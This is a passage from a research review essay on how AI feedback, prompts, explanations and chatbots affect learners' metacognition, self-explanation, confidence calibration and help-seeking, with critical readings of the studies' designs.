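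The feedback was also less metacognitive than its label suggests. One sample comment, on a multiple-choice question about web design, told the student to consider whether the question made sense without the answer options, whether the wrong answers all belonged to the same category, and whether a real-world example would improve the explanation. The AI had chosen every standard and hinted at most of the judgments. These are quite detailed directed prompts, so the experiment compared telling students what to think about with telling them what to change, and no student received an open question such as "What would you improve?"

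The study also had no group that worked without feedback, and the researchers did not test how students regulated their work once the comments stopped. The results therefore cannot show whether any of the three kinds of feedback strengthened or weakened self-regulation. Comparing students' first drafts across the three rounds could have provided some evidence, because a student who had learned to check the wrong answers she wrote should have written better ones in the third round before the AI commented. The researchers compared the resources that students submitted instead.

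### Getting students to answer

Alsaiari and colleagues found that few students revised after a metacognitive comment, but they could not tell what the other students had thought about it. Choi and colleagues asked students to write down their reflections. They ran two trials in an online master's course in data science at the University of Michigan, in which students could request hints from GPT-4 when their code failed.

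In the first trial, students got a reflection prompt before the hint, after it, or not at all. Answering was optional, and students answered significantly more often when the prompt came before the hint. When it came after, they wrote something in only 18 of 48 cases, and 11 of those answers were about the hint rather than their own work ("hint was not relevant", for example). Only 33 students took part fully, so the trial could not have detected modest effects on their programming. The difference in answers makes sense, though, because a student who is still stuck has a reason to describe her problem, while one who has just received a hint wants to try it.

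In the second trial, every prompt came before the hint, but the amount of direction varied. The open version was a single question about what bug the program might have. The directed version added questions about how the bug affected the program and how students might fix it. Students with the directed version were significantly more likely to propose a fix, but no more likely to describe the error or explain its cause. Choi and colleagues reasonably call these reflections higher in quality, but these students were asked for a fix, so the finding mainly shows that they answered the extra question.

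The directed group solved no more problems after the hint and rated the hints less favourably. Choi and colleagues attribute the lower ratings to mental effort, and worry that companies that train AI to satisfy users will train it to require too little effort from students. The effect on ratings is plausible but less certain than their statistics suggest, because the 64 active students requested 411 hints between them and the analysis treated each rating as if it came from a different person. The AI also used the students' reflections to write the hints, so the two groups may have received different hints.

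Some students used the box to ask the AI for help. One asked it to look at the code for a question, and another wrote "What's wrong?" If students think they have to write a reflection to get a hint, they may write whatever gets them a good hint. That could still make them describe the problem more clearly, as people sometimes find a mistake while explaining their work to a colleague, but they would have no reason to do it when no hint was available.

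Many students will not answer reflection prompts unless they have to. At EPFL, a technical university in Lausanne, Uittenhove, Ellis and Mumenthaler (2025), in *Metacognitive Reflection in the Era of Generative AI*, reported on a chatbot that coached students in reflection in three educational settings. The chatbot stayed relevant and gave sound recommendations, but students participated little. Those who reported better self-regulation were not consistently more engaged. The researchers found no evidence that greater engagement improved learning, although they caution that engagement may be a poor measure of what students gained. They suggest adding scripts or further AI agents to ensure that students reach certain points in the reflection. This would probably produce more reflection, but it would give students less say over whether and when to reflect.

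*How Adding Metacognitive Requirements in Support of AI Feedback in Practice Exams* (Ahmad, Karger and Ravi, 2025) describes practice exams in a biology course for 1,002 students. To make students reflect, the exams required them to rate their confidence in each answer and explain it before moving on. The software then told some students only whether they were right, referred others to the textbook, and gave the rest feedback written by GPT-4o. The kind of feedback made no significant difference to exam results. In surveys and interviews, however, students reported that they went on to use the confidence ratings and explanations in their real exams.

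If the students did explain their answers to themselves without the software, the requirement gave them that habit. But the evidence is their own account, and every student who used the practice exams had to meet the requirement, so the experiment cannot show whether other students did so just as often.

### Four weeks of AI coaching in second-language writing

*Personalized GenAI coaching and self-regulation in L2 writing* (Yuan, 2026) tested students without AI before and after four weeks of prompting. Of the 100 Chinese undergraduates learning English who took part, 92 finished. In week 1, they wrote an essay without AI and filled in questionnaires on self-regulation and dependence on AI. From week 2 to week 5, they wrote one essay a week with an AI that also prompted them, for example when they stopped adding words or drifted off topic. The prompts then ended all at once. In weeks 6 and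 9, the students again wrote without AI and repeated the questionnaires.

Both groups received prompts under the same rules, but the content differed. In the template group, a prompt might tell a student to review her thesis statement, then ask whether she found the suggestion helpful. In the coaching group, the AI pointed out something in a student's essay, explained why a strategy would help, and asked an open question about what to do next. A filter blocked direct corrections.

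| Average score | Week 1 | Week 6 | Week 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-reported self-regulation (1–5), coaching | 3.14 | 3.56 | 3.83 |
| Self-reported self-regulation (1–5), templates | 3.15 | 3.34 | 3.62 |
| Self-reported AI dependency (1–5), coaching | 3.01 | 2.67 | 2.53 |
| Self-reported AI dependency (1–5), templates | 3.10 | 2.90 | 2.75 |
| Unaided essay (34–100), coaching | 70.5 | 74.5 | 73.9 |
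| Unaided essay (34–100), templates | 69.6 | 71.3 | 71.5 |

Changes in self-reported self-regulation and dependency differed significantly between the two groups, and both differences favored coaching. The gap in dependency remained significant in weeks 6 and 9, but the gap in self-regulation was not significant in either week alone after correction for multiple comparisons. Essay scores rose in both groups, but the evidence that they rose by different amounts was too weak to rely on.

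The results are evidence against the idea that a month of AI prompts causes an obvious decline. Unaided essays did not get worse in either group, and reported self-regulation kept rising for three weeks after the prompts stopped. But there was no group without prompts, so students may have improved because they had written more essays or were taking other English classes. They might have improved even more without the prompts.

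The measures are also imprecise. An essay score reflects vocabulary and grammar as well as planning and checking. The dependency questionnaire includes statements about how useful AI is and how well it seems to understand the student's feelings, so a lower score may mean only that the student likes AI less. Yuan acknowledges both problems. The comparison still suggests that explaining why a strategy matters does no harm and may help. But the coaching prompts were also more personal and contained a better question, and the design cannot separate the effects of these features.

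### A habit or a replacement for the learner's own decision

Prompts might give people the habit of reflecting, or they might replace the decision to reflect. Zimmerman's observation about students who record their own studying is evidence that prompts could build the habit. A meta-analysis by Dignath, van Ewijk and colleagues (2023) of 32 intervention studies with 3,492 participants examined self-monitoring tools, such as learning journals and rubrics. It found support for this reactivity effect, in which monitoring a behavior changes it. An AI that asks students to monitor their studying could have the same effect. In *Evaluation of an AI-Based Feedback System for Enhancing Self-Regulated Learning*, Rakhmetov, Sadvakassova and colleagues found that online students who received adaptive AI feedback on how they studied started tasks earlier and kept more regular routines than students without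 it. However, the AI kept sending feedback throughout the course, so the result doesn't show whether students would keep these habits without it.

Prompts can stand in for some self-regulation. *Effects of self-regulated learning prompts on statistical problem-solving by goal orientation* cites an experiment in which students formed more accurate mental models with prompts than without, and concludes that outside prompting can substitute, at least temporarily, for regulation that a student has not yet internalised. This is harmless if the student did not already have the skill and later acquires it. *Designing for Self-Regulation*, a 2026 review of 19 studies of metacognitive prompts, warns that relying too much on AI prompts may reduce autonomy. De Jong raises a similar concern, but neither warning is based on a measured loss of unaided regulation.

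Most of these experiments observed students' self-regulation only while the prompts were present, when both accounts predict the same behavior. But each account may be right about a different part of the prompt. The care worker may well remember its content. Once the message has made her compare several sheets with the notes, she knows what a complete sheet contains and can use that knowledge anywhere. But she gets no practice at noticing when to compare, because the software always supplies the cue.

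How much this matters depends on whether the student would have noticed by herself. Novices, as Zimmerman describes them, skip careful forethought anyway, so a prompt replaces little and may teach them what to look for. An experienced nurse who already checks every sheet has less to gain, which would fit the tiny effect that Thomann and Deutscher found for working adults. Constant prompting could also displace her habit of checking. No experiment has shown that it does, but the same message before every submission offers her little benefit to justify the risk.

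Students can also choose their own prompts. In later experiments, Bannert and colleagues had university students decide before studying which prompts would appear and when. In one, these students did better on transfer questions than students with no prompts. The software still interrupts them, but they have already decided that they will need to stop and what to ask themselves. The care worker could do the same without a computer by writing "Any medication changes?" at the top of the printed handover sheet, where she would see it in the corridor.

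## Summaries and explanations written by the AI in the learner's place

A learner who gets a prompt still has to find the answer herself, but she can also ask a chatbot for it. The chatbot can summarise a chapter she was supposed to read, or explain a doctor's decision before she has tried to work it out. Psychologists were studying what people learn by explaining material themselves long before chatbots existed, and some also tested what happens when learners can get a ready-made explanation with a click.

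### What a faulty explanation can reveal

A self-explanation is the learner's own explanation of the material. Suppose the man's tablets were for high blood pressure, and the care worker wants to understand why the doctor stopped them. She closes the notes and writes, "His blood pressure is normal now, so he doesn't need them any more."

To write this, she had to recall what the tablets were for and what his recent readings were. When she reads it back, she remembers that several other residents take the same tablets and have normal readings too, and no doctor has stopped theirs. Their readings are normal because they take the tablets. A normal reading therefore can't be the whole reason, and she realises she doesn't know why the doctor stopped his. She goes back to the notes and finds that the man had fallen twice after getting out of his chair, and his blood pressure dropped sharply whenever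 he stood. Her new explanation is that the tablets were lowering his pressure too far when he stood, which made him dizzy, and that the doctor thought another fall was the greater danger.

A chatbot with the same notes might have written, "The doctor stopped the tablets because they were contributing to falls caused by low blood pressure on standing." She would probably have understood this correct explanation, but she could still have believed that people can stop taking blood pressure tablets once their readings are normal, because the two ideas don't obviously conflict. Her mistake might only have become apparent when another resident asked her whether he still needed his tablets.

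In her own attempt, she used both parts of metacognition. She noticed that her explanation did not fit the facts (monitoring) and went back to the notes (control). But if she had been satisfied with her first sentence, she would have rehearsed a false belief, and the chatbot's version would have helped her more.

A more thorough explanation from the AI would not entirely solve the problem. For *Eliciting Self-Explanations Improves Understanding*, Chi, de Leeuw and colleagues (1994) examined four highly rated biology textbooks and found that all of them left out connections a reader needs. The passage they used in their experiment described the valves in veins but did not explain why the pulmonary vein has none. A book that spelled out every connection would be far too long. A chatbot can fill any of these gaps on request, but the reader has to notice the gap first.

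### Experiments on self-explanation before AI

In 1989, Chi and colleagues asked eight college students to study worked examples in physics (problems shown with each step of the solution) and to explain aloud whatever they understood. The four students who later solved the most problems got 82% correct and had given about 15 explanations per example. The other four got 46% correct and had given about three. But the students decided how much to explain, and abler students may have had more to explain.

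The 1994 experiment dealt with this by asking pupils to explain what they read. Fourteen American eighth-graders explained each sentence of a 101-sentence passage on the circulatory system, while ten others read the passage twice, so that both groups spent roughly the same time on it. The pupils who explained improved more from the first test to the second. All of those who explained most ended with a correct picture of how blood circulates, while many of the other pupils did not. The experiment was small, with only 24 children, and the comparison between those who explained more and less has the same weakness as the 1989 study.

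Chi and colleagues connected their result with the generation effect, reported by Slamecka and Graf in 1978, in which people remember a word better if they produce it from a clue than if they read it. This effect concerns memory for single items, so it cannot show that people understand more when they explain. Chi and colleagues also cited a review by Webb of 19 studies of pupils learning mathematics and computing in small groups. Pupils who gave elaborate explanations tended to achieve more, but receiving such explanations had few significant benefits. This finding is close to the worry about AI, though again the pupils who explained were probably those who already knew most.

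A 2018 meta-analysis by Bisra and colleagues combined the later experiments, covering 64 studies with nearly 6,000 participants (ZME Science, 2018). Students learned more when they explained the material themselves than when an instructor explained it, and they learned least with no explanation. An AI's explanation may therefore help a student who would otherwise have none, even if she would learn more by working it out herself.

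Clearing House Unterricht's *Self-explanation as a learning strategy* (2023), a German summary for teachers, reports that asking learners to self-explain had an average effect of 0.55 standard deviations across school students and adults. The effect was 0.79 in the 14 studies where learners were studying a text. Prompts that asked for metacognitive comments, rather than explanations of the subject, had an effect of 0.19. Only three studies used such prompts, so the figure is rough, but it suggests that "Why did the doctor stop the tablets?" may teach the care worker more than "How well do you understand this case?" She can also use her answer to the question about the tablets to check her understanding.

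### Supplied explanations that discourage the learner's own

An AI tutor often asks the student a question and also offers the answer. Schworm and Renkl, in *Learning by Solved Example Problems*, tested that combination with 80 German student teachers, whose average age was 22. A computer program showed them well and badly designed worked examples to teach them how to design good ones for their pupils. They were randomly assigned to four groups of 20. One group had to write answers to 13 prompts, which asked why one design was better than another. Another could click on a picture of an expert teacher to hear explanations, which in effect answered those prompts. A third group had both the prompts and the explanations, and the fourth had neither.

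| Support | Test score, out of 34 | How much they thought they had learned (1–6) | Points made in written explanations | Minutes spent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 20.4 | 3.6 | – | 24 |
| Expert explanations only | 22.8 | 4.2 | – | 30 |
| Prompts only | 25.8 | 4.0 | 19.8 | 47 |
| Prompts and expert explanations | 23.9 | 3.8 | 16.9 | 50 |

Prompts raised scores by 5.4 points when no expert explanation was available, but by only 1.1 points when one was. Students who could look up an expert explanation also wrote less of their own, and students who wrote more tended to score higher. Schworm and Renkl concluded that the supplied explanations had led students to self-explain less and therefore learn less. They wrote about the effect again in a 2006 journal article, *Computer-supported example-based learning: When instructional explanations reduce self-explanations*.

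There is fairly good evidence that prompts helped less when the answers were available, but weaker evidence that adding the answers did harm. The drop in written points, from 25.8 to 23.9, was significant only on a one-sided test and could easily be chance with 20 students in a group. The students with prompts also spent far longer on the program, although time did not predict scores within any group.

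The students asked for an expert explanation only about four times on average, but other learners have shown less restraint. Schworm and Renkl cite Aleven and Koedinger's study of tutoring software, in which more than 80% of the time students skipped help that required them to explain something and went straight to help that contained the solution. A general chatbot makes this even easier, because the student can ask for the solution in the box where she was supposed to write her explanation.

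The group given expert explanations without prompts believed it had learned the most, but both groups given prompts scored higher. If students choose AI tools by how much they feel they are learning, they may prefer the ones that explain everything.

### When an example teaches more than practice

Novices often learn a skill better by studying a series of worked examples than by seeing one and then solving problems. LearnLab's *Does learning from worked-out examples improve tutored problem solving?* explains that beginners who don't have to search for a solution have more attention left to explain it to themselves. Worked examples don't guarantee that they will do so. The eight physics students of 1989 all had the same examples but differed in how much they explained.

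The strongest evidence that AI-written content can teach comes from *Coach not crutch* (Lira, Rogers and colleagues, 2025), which reports three large experiments on job cover letters. Participants first spent two minutes improving a badly written letter. They then had a short lesson on five principles of professional writing, such as "less is more", and practised on another letter in one of several ways. Finally, they all rewrote a new letter without AI.

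In the first experiment, some of the 2,238 adults practised with a tool that instantly rewrote the letter according to the principles. They typed about a quarter as much as those who practised alone and reported less effort, but their final letters were 0.38 standard deviations better. The advantage was about the same a day later. When the researchers described the experiment to 150 other people, nearly two-thirds ranked practising alone above practising with AI.

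The second experiment compared the tool with professional editors, who averaged 25 years of experience and both rewrote and commented on participants' letters. People who used the AI wrote slightly better final letters than those who worked with an editor (by 0.20 standard deviations), but independent judges were no more likely to want to interview them.

The third experiment, with 2,003 adults, tested why the tool helped. One group did no practice and only looked at a letter the AI had rewritten. They spent about three minutes less on this stage than people who practised alone, yet their final letters were better by 0.37 standard deviations and as good as those of people who had used the tool. The next day, the example group and the tool group both still did better than people who had practised alone.

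However, the study compared AI with a form of practice that taught almost nothing. A day after the first experiment, people who had practised alone wrote no better than people who had not practised at all. The researchers also used an AI model, GPT-4o, to score the letters on the same five principles that the tool applied. Human raters largely agreed with its scores, but the scores measure a style that is easy to see in a finished letter. By contrast, Lira and colleagues point out, the answer to a maths or programming problem often does not show how someone reached it. They tested only a single use of AI, and say that repeated use might bring smaller benefits or even harm.

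### Whether the learner still processes the material

The helpful cases seem to differ from the harmful ones in whether the learner still processes the material, by relating it to what she knows, testing it or using it. People who looked at the rewritten letter had just tried to improve one themselves, had learned five principles to look for, and knew they would have to write another. *The Path to Conversational AI Tutors* (Vanacore, Closser and colleagues, 2026) reports that human tutors' explanations also work best when students explain them to themselves and rephrase them.

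Researchers can't test the condition that learners must process the material if they apply it only after they know the results, because they can then conclude that everyone who learned must have processed it. They need evidence of processing other than the final score. Lira and colleagues did not measure what people thought about as they read the example.

In *RelianceScope*, Jin, Chen and colleagues (2026) used chat logs and records of code edits to classify how students used AI answers. Use is passive if the student pastes the answer in, retypes it character by character, or reads it and moves on. It is active if she adapts the answer or asks what part of it means, and constructive if she experiments with it or uses it to build something of her own. By this standard, a student can type a great deal without thinking much, so the keystrokes that Lira and colleagues counted are a poor guide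 to thinking.

They similarly classified the questions asked by 79 college students learning web programming. The combination that showed the most reliance on the AI, a passive request followed by passive use of the answer, accounted for 44% of cases. In surveys, students described two difficulties that went with this reliance: working out exactly what they didn't know, and fitting the AI's code into their own. Better self-regulation might have helped them work out what they didn't know, but students who can't do this are also the most likely to need an explanation.

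### Programmers learning with an AI assistant

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) studied adults learning something new for their work. They recruited 52 programmers, most aged 25 to 35, who used Python at least weekly but had never used Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once. The programmers had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, working from short written instructions. Half of them, chosen at random, also had an assistant running on GPT-4o, which could write the full solution. Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without AI.

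According to Anthropic, where Tamkin works, the group with AI averaged 50% on the quiz and the group without it averaged 67%, a difference of about 0.74 standard deviations. The AI group did not finish significantly faster, partly because some people spent several minutes deciding what to ask. The gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code. Programmers without AI had run into more errors during the tasks and had to fix them alone, much as the care worker had to fix her explanation of the tablets.

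In the experiment, people who had AI learned less about Trio in that half-hour. This does not show that anyone lost a skill, since none of them knew Trio beforehand and the quiz did not test how they planned or checked their work. The conditions also encouraged delegation, as many workplaces do. The researchers told everyone to finish as fast as they could, prompted the AI group to use the assistant, and paid a flat fee.

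Shen and Tamkin then watched the screen recordings and sorted most of the AI group by how they had used the assistant.

| How they used the AI | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then had it write the code | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Repeatedly had it fix or check their code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
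| Asked only about concepts and fixed errors alone | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Had it write the code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |

The people who had the AI write their code and then asked about it scored more than twice as high as those who handed over everything, though both groups began in almost the same way. If the difference is real, programmers lose little by having the AI write the solution, as with a worked example, provided they then work to understand it. But only two people did this, and everyone chose how to work. Stronger programmers may have been more curious about the code or better able to ask about it. The seven who asked only about concepts scored about the same as the average programmer without AI, so thoughtful use may have avoided the loss without adding any benefit.

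People who repeatedly had the AI check and fix their code scored lowest. They were active, sending more requests than most and taking the longest, but they relied on the AI to find their mistakes, which is the part of the work closest to monitoring.

GPT-4o was released in 2024, and current coding agents can complete much larger tasks from one instruction. Shen and Tamkin expected such tools to reduce learning further, because users would not have to think about what to ask.

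Two other studies found similar patterns, but neither could rule out that the patterns arose because different kinds of people use AI differently. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) gave people logic puzzles without AI, then with AI available on request, then without it again. Those who requested help did worse on the final puzzles, perhaps because struggling people were more likely to ask. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a site for competitive programming, from 2018 to 2025. Users whose practice records showed stronger signs of AI use improved more slowly, except for those on the rosters of two elite programming contests. The study's explanation for this exception is that the contests select people who use AI alongside practice rather than in place of it.

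### Summaries and memory for the material

A student who summarises a chapter has to decide which points matter and how they connect. If an AI writes the summary, she can learn those points without making these decisions, and she may not discover that she would have chosen the wrong points.

Some experiments have found that people remember or understand less of their material when they use AI. Kewenig, Tankelevitch and colleagues (2026), in *Metacognitive Scaffolds Create Productive Friction for AI-Assisted Knowledge Work*, cite one by Kreijkes and colleagues in secondary schools and another by Zhi, Kumar and Lee on workplace tasks. They also describe a study by Zindulka and colleagues in which people developed ideas with and without AI. A week later, the participants were less accurate about which ideas were their own and which were the AI's, especially when they had mixed the two. A student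 who misremembers an AI's explanation as her own could easily overrate her ability to write the next one.

Kewenig and colleagues' own experiment suggests that the work a person does before the AI writes also matters. They asked 297 workers to write professional briefs with an AI that could draft the text. For the first brief, some participants had to specify their message, reader and purpose and then choose a structure before the AI produced a draft. These participants wrote better briefs, and there was some evidence that they remembered the topics better three days later. They also found the AI less helpful and the work more demanding. Because the AI wrote text for everyone, people may not need to write every sentence themselves to remember the material.

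### Trying first and asking the AI afterwards

A simple way to make students process the material is to have them attempt the task before they consult the AI. Wong and Qiu (2026), in *Think first, ChatGPT later*, tested this by asking 196 university students to think of creative ways to improve a product. One group worked alone, and another used ChatGPT however they liked. A third group came up with their own ideas first, then used ChatGPT to improve, develop and evaluate them. Afterwards, everyone had to invent a new product without AI.

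Students who used ChatGPT freely produced the most creative solutions to the first task, but on the second they did only about as well as students who had never had it. The students who had thought first gained no advantage on the first task but outperformed both other groups on the second.

Records of students' ChatGPT use support the idea that processing made the difference. Students with free use most often told it to generate the solutions. Those who had thought first more often used it to work on ideas they already had, and this statistically accounted for part of their later advantage in originality. However, they had also received guidance on what to do with ChatGPT after thinking of ideas, and no group used the AI first and thought afterwards. The experiment therefore shows the value of the whole method but cannot isolate the effect of the order. Students with free use ended up no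 less creative than students who had worked alone, which is a milder result than the usual warnings about AI suggest.

The cover letter experiments followed the same order to some extent, because everyone had tried to improve a letter before seeing the AI's version.

Asking students to try first suits those who already know something about the topic, while research on worked examples favours showing beginners the solution early. If the care worker knows what the tablets do, she can attempt an explanation and compare it with the chatbot's to see what she missed. If she has never studied blood pressure, her attempt will be a guess, and she may do better to read an explained case first. She can then close it and try to explain why a doctor has stopped a different resident's tablets, before asking the chatbot whether she is right.

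## Judging one's own understanding and deciding when to ask for help

Suppose the care worker has just read a chatbot's explanation of why the doctor stopped the man's tablets. Before she moves on to another case, she has to judge whether she understands this one. She can't observe her own understanding directly, so she relies on cues, such as how easy the explanation was to read or how quickly an answer comes to mind. If she decides she doesn't understand, she must choose between working it out alone and asking for more help.

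### Confidence from a clear explanation

Fluency is the ease with which someone reads, hears or recalls something. It is often a reasonable cue to understanding, because people usually find it easier to read about things they already know. But a text can also be easy to read because it is well written. Chatbots write clearly about almost anything, so the care worker may read a paragraph on blood pressure without a pause and conclude that she could have explained the case herself. She would get a better cue by closing the chat and explaining the case to a colleague, because anything that came easily would then come from her own memory.

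*Designing Against Deskilling* (Maier, Schwabe and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research in which learners who had support while studying overestimated how well they would do without it. It also cites an experiment in which high school students who practised maths with unrestricted ChatGPT did worse in a later exam without it and did not realise it. According to *A Scoping Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition*, novices are especially likely to accept fluent AI answers without checking them. That makes sense, because an experienced nurse would notice if the explanation left out the man's falls, whereas a novice has little to check it against.

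### A worked example of calibration

A simple measure of calibration, the match between confidence and actual performance, is calibration bias:

calibration bias = mean confidence − proportion correct

Suppose the care worker answers five questions about medication without AI and rates how sure she is of each answer.

| Question | Confidence | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | Right |
| 2 | 90% | Right |
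| 3 | 80% | Wrong |
| 4 | 70% | Right |
| 5 | 70% | Wrong |

A student who gets three out of five questions right (60%) with a mean confidence of 80% has a bias of +20 percentage points, which means she is overconfident. A negative bias would mean she was underconfident. If a polished explanation then raised her mean confidence to 90% but she still got three out of five, her bias would grow to +30 points with no change in skill.

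If she had rated all five answers at 60%, her bias would have been zero, but her ratings would not have shown her which answers to revise. For that she needs metacognitive sensitivity, which means being more confident when right than when wrong. To measure it, a researcher can pair each of her three right answers with each of her two wrong ones and count how often the right answer had the higher rating. It did in four of the six pairs, and one pair was tied. Counting the tie as half gives 4.5 out of 6, or 0.75. Random ratings would score 0.5 on average, and perfect sensitivity would score 1.

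### Judging work done with AI

In *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser*, Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2024) asked 246 US adults to solve 20 logic problems from a law school admission test with help from GPT-4o. On average, participants got 13.0 right but thought they had got 16.5. In an earlier study, 3,543 people took the same test without AI and averaged about 9.5.

People overestimate their performance even without AI, although Aalto University's announcement of the research, *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance*, presents this as a problem with using ChatGPT. The second experiment by Fernandes and colleagues shows how much people overestimate themselves without AI, because it compared 245 people who used AI with 207 who did not. The researchers promised both groups extra money for estimating their scores accurately.

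| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Problems solved, out of 20 | 13.3 | 9.7 |
| Participants' own estimate | 17.1 | 13.6 |
| Overestimate | 3.8 | 3.9 |
| Mean confidence when right | 86% | 78% |
| Mean confidence when wrong | 83% | 73% |
| Metacognitive sensitivity | 0.62 | 0.61 |

AI raised people's scores and their estimates of those scores by about the same amount, so they misjudged themselves about as much as people without it. In their first experiment, Fernandes and colleagues found roughly twice as much bias as in the earlier sample, but the difference did not reappear when they collected their own comparison group.

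Normally the weakest performers overestimate their scores the most, a pattern known as the Dunning-Kruger effect. In this study, the pattern was clear in the group without AI but much weaker in the group with AI. This may be because most AI users scored close to what ChatGPT scored alone, so there were smaller differences in performance for them to misjudge. People who rated their technical knowledge of AI more highly tended to overestimate their scores a little more.

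All of these estimates concern work done with AI, but students also need to know what they can do alone. In their first experiment, Fernandes and colleagues asked participants how many of the problems they could solve without AI. Participants estimated 11.6 before starting and gave the same estimate after about 40 minutes with ChatGPT, so using the AI had apparently not raised their opinion of their own ability. But they were trying to get answers, often by pasting in the whole question. Someone who reads an explanation in order to learn may find it harder to separate what she knows from what she has just read.

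The effect of AI on calibration may also depend on which parts of a decision people hand over. *Cognitive Offloading to AI Distorts Confidence Calibration* describes an experiment with diagnostic decisions in which confidence matched accuracy best among people without AI. Those who handed over the judgement became overconfident, and those who handed over both memory and judgement became underconfident. Perhaps people who still remember the evidence feel that they made the decision themselves, while people who remember little of it have little to base their confidence on.

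### A chatbot that asks about confidence

A chatbot can also ask learners to judge themselves. *An AI chatbot’s feedback style can alter your brain activity during learning* (Petrova, 2025) describes an experiment that tested this while recording brain activity. The original paper is *Effects of different AI-driven Chatbot feedback on learning outcomes and brain activity*, by Yin, Xu, Pan and Hu, in *npj Science of Learning*.

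In a study by Yin and colleagues, a chatbot taught 93 college students about the heart and blood vessels in 15 short modules. After each module, every student rated their own understanding. The chatbot then asked one group questions such as "What is the most challenging part?", encouraged or reassured a second group, and told the rest to take a break before continuing. The researchers called the questions metacognitive feedback, but the questions contained no information about the student's work, so they were closer to reflective prompts.

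Students who got the questions had the highest metacognitive sensitivity and did best on a transfer test, in which they applied their knowledge to unfamiliar problems. On a test of remembered facts, both they and the encouraged students did better than those told to take a break. All the students rated their understanding, so rating alone cannot explain the differences. The questions probably made students think more about their ratings. However, the students told to take a break are a weak comparison, because they got the same message whatever rating they gave.

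The brain recordings are weaker evidence that the questions helped than the comparison of test results between groups. Among students who got the questions, those with more activity in the frontopolar area, a region at the front of the brain that researchers associate with self-reflection, also had higher sensitivity. Petrova calls this a strong neurological link, but a correlation within a third of the students cannot show that the questions improved their judgement by activating that region. The students also took the tests after a single session with the chatbot, so the experiment cannot show whether they would keep questioning their own understanding without the chatbot.

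### Internal feedback and the AI's verdict

Students can produce feedback for themselves. Butler and Winne, in *Feedback and Self-Regulated Learning* (1995), described how learners monitor their work against their goals as they go. When they notice a gap, they have internal feedback that they can act on without anyone else's comment. Nicol, in *The Power of Internal Feedback* (2021), argued that people make such comparisons all the time, and that teachers can make them more productive by giving students something to compare their work with, such as a good example, and asking them to write down what they notice.

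A chatbot can judge a learner's draft before she has compared it with anything herself. If the care worker pastes in her draft and the chatbot replies that it contains no specific strategy, she can add one in a minute, but the chatbot has found the gap for her. If she had first compared her draft with a strong reflection on a different incident, she might have noticed that its writer named something to do differently and she did not. At the next handover she will need to make a similar comparison herself, between what she has said and what is on the sheet.

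A chatbot's feedback on a draft may be more useful after the student has judged the draft herself. If she thinks her plan is specific and the chatbot's feedback labels it vague, she has a reason to reread it and decide which assessment is right. It is easiest to accept the chatbot's assessment when she hasn't formed her own.

The evidence that AI verdicts displace learners' own comparisons is mostly indirect. Fan and colleagues could not tell from the logs they analysed what students were comparing when they turned to ChatGPT. In Shen and Tamkin's study, the programmers who had the AI check their code got low quiz scores, but there were only four of them, and they may have needed more checking because they understood less.

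### Training students to predict their marks

*The impact of artificial intelligence on students' metacognition*, a systematic review, found that AI helped students' planning and monitoring most clearly when their use of it had some structure, such as task-specific prompts or training from a teacher. One way to provide that structure is calibration training, in which learners judge their own work first and then compare their judgement with an outside one.

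Dai (2026), in *Rethinking AI-assisted writing instruction*, tested two kinds of training with 120 undergraduates studying English at a Chinese university. The students wrote four essays over six weeks and got feedback from Claude Sonnet 4, an AI model, on only the second and third. One group received calibration training, in which they studied sample essays of different quality, predicted their own marks, compared the predictions with teachers' marks and noted whether they tended to predict too high or too low. A second group learned a four-step script for deciding which AI suggestions to use. A third did both, and a fourth used the AI without training.

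| Training | Average error in predicted mark, out of 100 | Predictions more than 5 points too high | Average gain between drafts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.2 | 23% | 3.1 |
| Feedback script | 4.4 | 33% | 6.1 |
| Calibration | 2.3 | 5% | 4.6 |
| Both | 4.6 | 30% | 7.9 |

Dai concludes that calibration training improved students' judgement. This is doubtful because the group that did both activities had the same calibration training but predicted their marks no better than students with no training. Dai suggests that the two activities may have competed for their attention. Alternatively, the calibration-only group may simply have been better at predicting marks, since it was already more accurate on the first essay. Dai adjusted for this difference statistically, but that does not explain why the same training failed in the other group.

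The results show that students can write better without getting better at judging their work. Those who did both kinds of training improved their drafts the most but also misjudged their marks by the most. It is less clear why their drafts improved. The script was supposed to help students use the AI's suggestions well, but Dai gives two sets of figures for how often they did so, and the sets differ on which group did best.

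Dai asked the students to predict their marks even on the last essay, which they wrote without AI. The experiment therefore tested whether they could judge their work when asked, but not whether they would think to do so on their own.

### Asking for a hint or for the answer

After a learner judges that she is stuck, she exercises control by deciding whether to ask for help and how much to ask for. Maier and colleagues draw on an older distinction between instrumental requests, which are for enough help to continue with the problem, and executive requests, which are for the solution. "What should I look for in the notes when a doctor stops blood pressure tablets?" is instrumental, because the care worker still has to find the falls and connect them with the tablets. "Why did the doctor stop the tablets?" is executive, because she only has to read the answer.

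Asking for the answer instead of a hint, known as an executive request, is sometimes appropriate. If a resident is dizzy and about to stand up, the student should ask a nurse what to do. When she is studying, however, the best request depends on what she can already do, so poor monitoring of her own understanding leads to poor requests. She won't ask when she should if she is overconfident, and if she is underconfident, she may ask for an answer she could have found herself.

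Before chatbots, Roll, Aleven and colleagues tried to teach good help-seeking directly. In *Improving Students' Help-Seeking Skills Using Metacognitive Feedback in an Intelligent Tutoring System* (2011), they added a program called the Help Tutor to school geometry software that offered hints on request. The Help Tutor tracked how students used the hints and commented immediately when they used them badly, for example by clicking through without reading.

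In a first study, with 58 students, the comments improved how students sought help while using the software. In a second, with 67, the researchers also taught students about help-seeking and supported them in assessing their own knowledge. Students given this support still used hints more deliberately than other students during the following month, when they worked on new geometry topics without the comments, but they did not learn more geometry.

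This is good evidence that students can keep a habit of self-regulation after the software that taught it stops commenting. But it comes from school pupils and from software with a fixed set of hints, and in the second study we cannot separate the effect of the comments from that of the teaching. The lack of any gain in geometry is another reason for caution. The hints may not have helped even the students who used them well very much, or the researchers' rules for good help-seeking may not have described what these students needed.

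### AI-written notes on how people use AI

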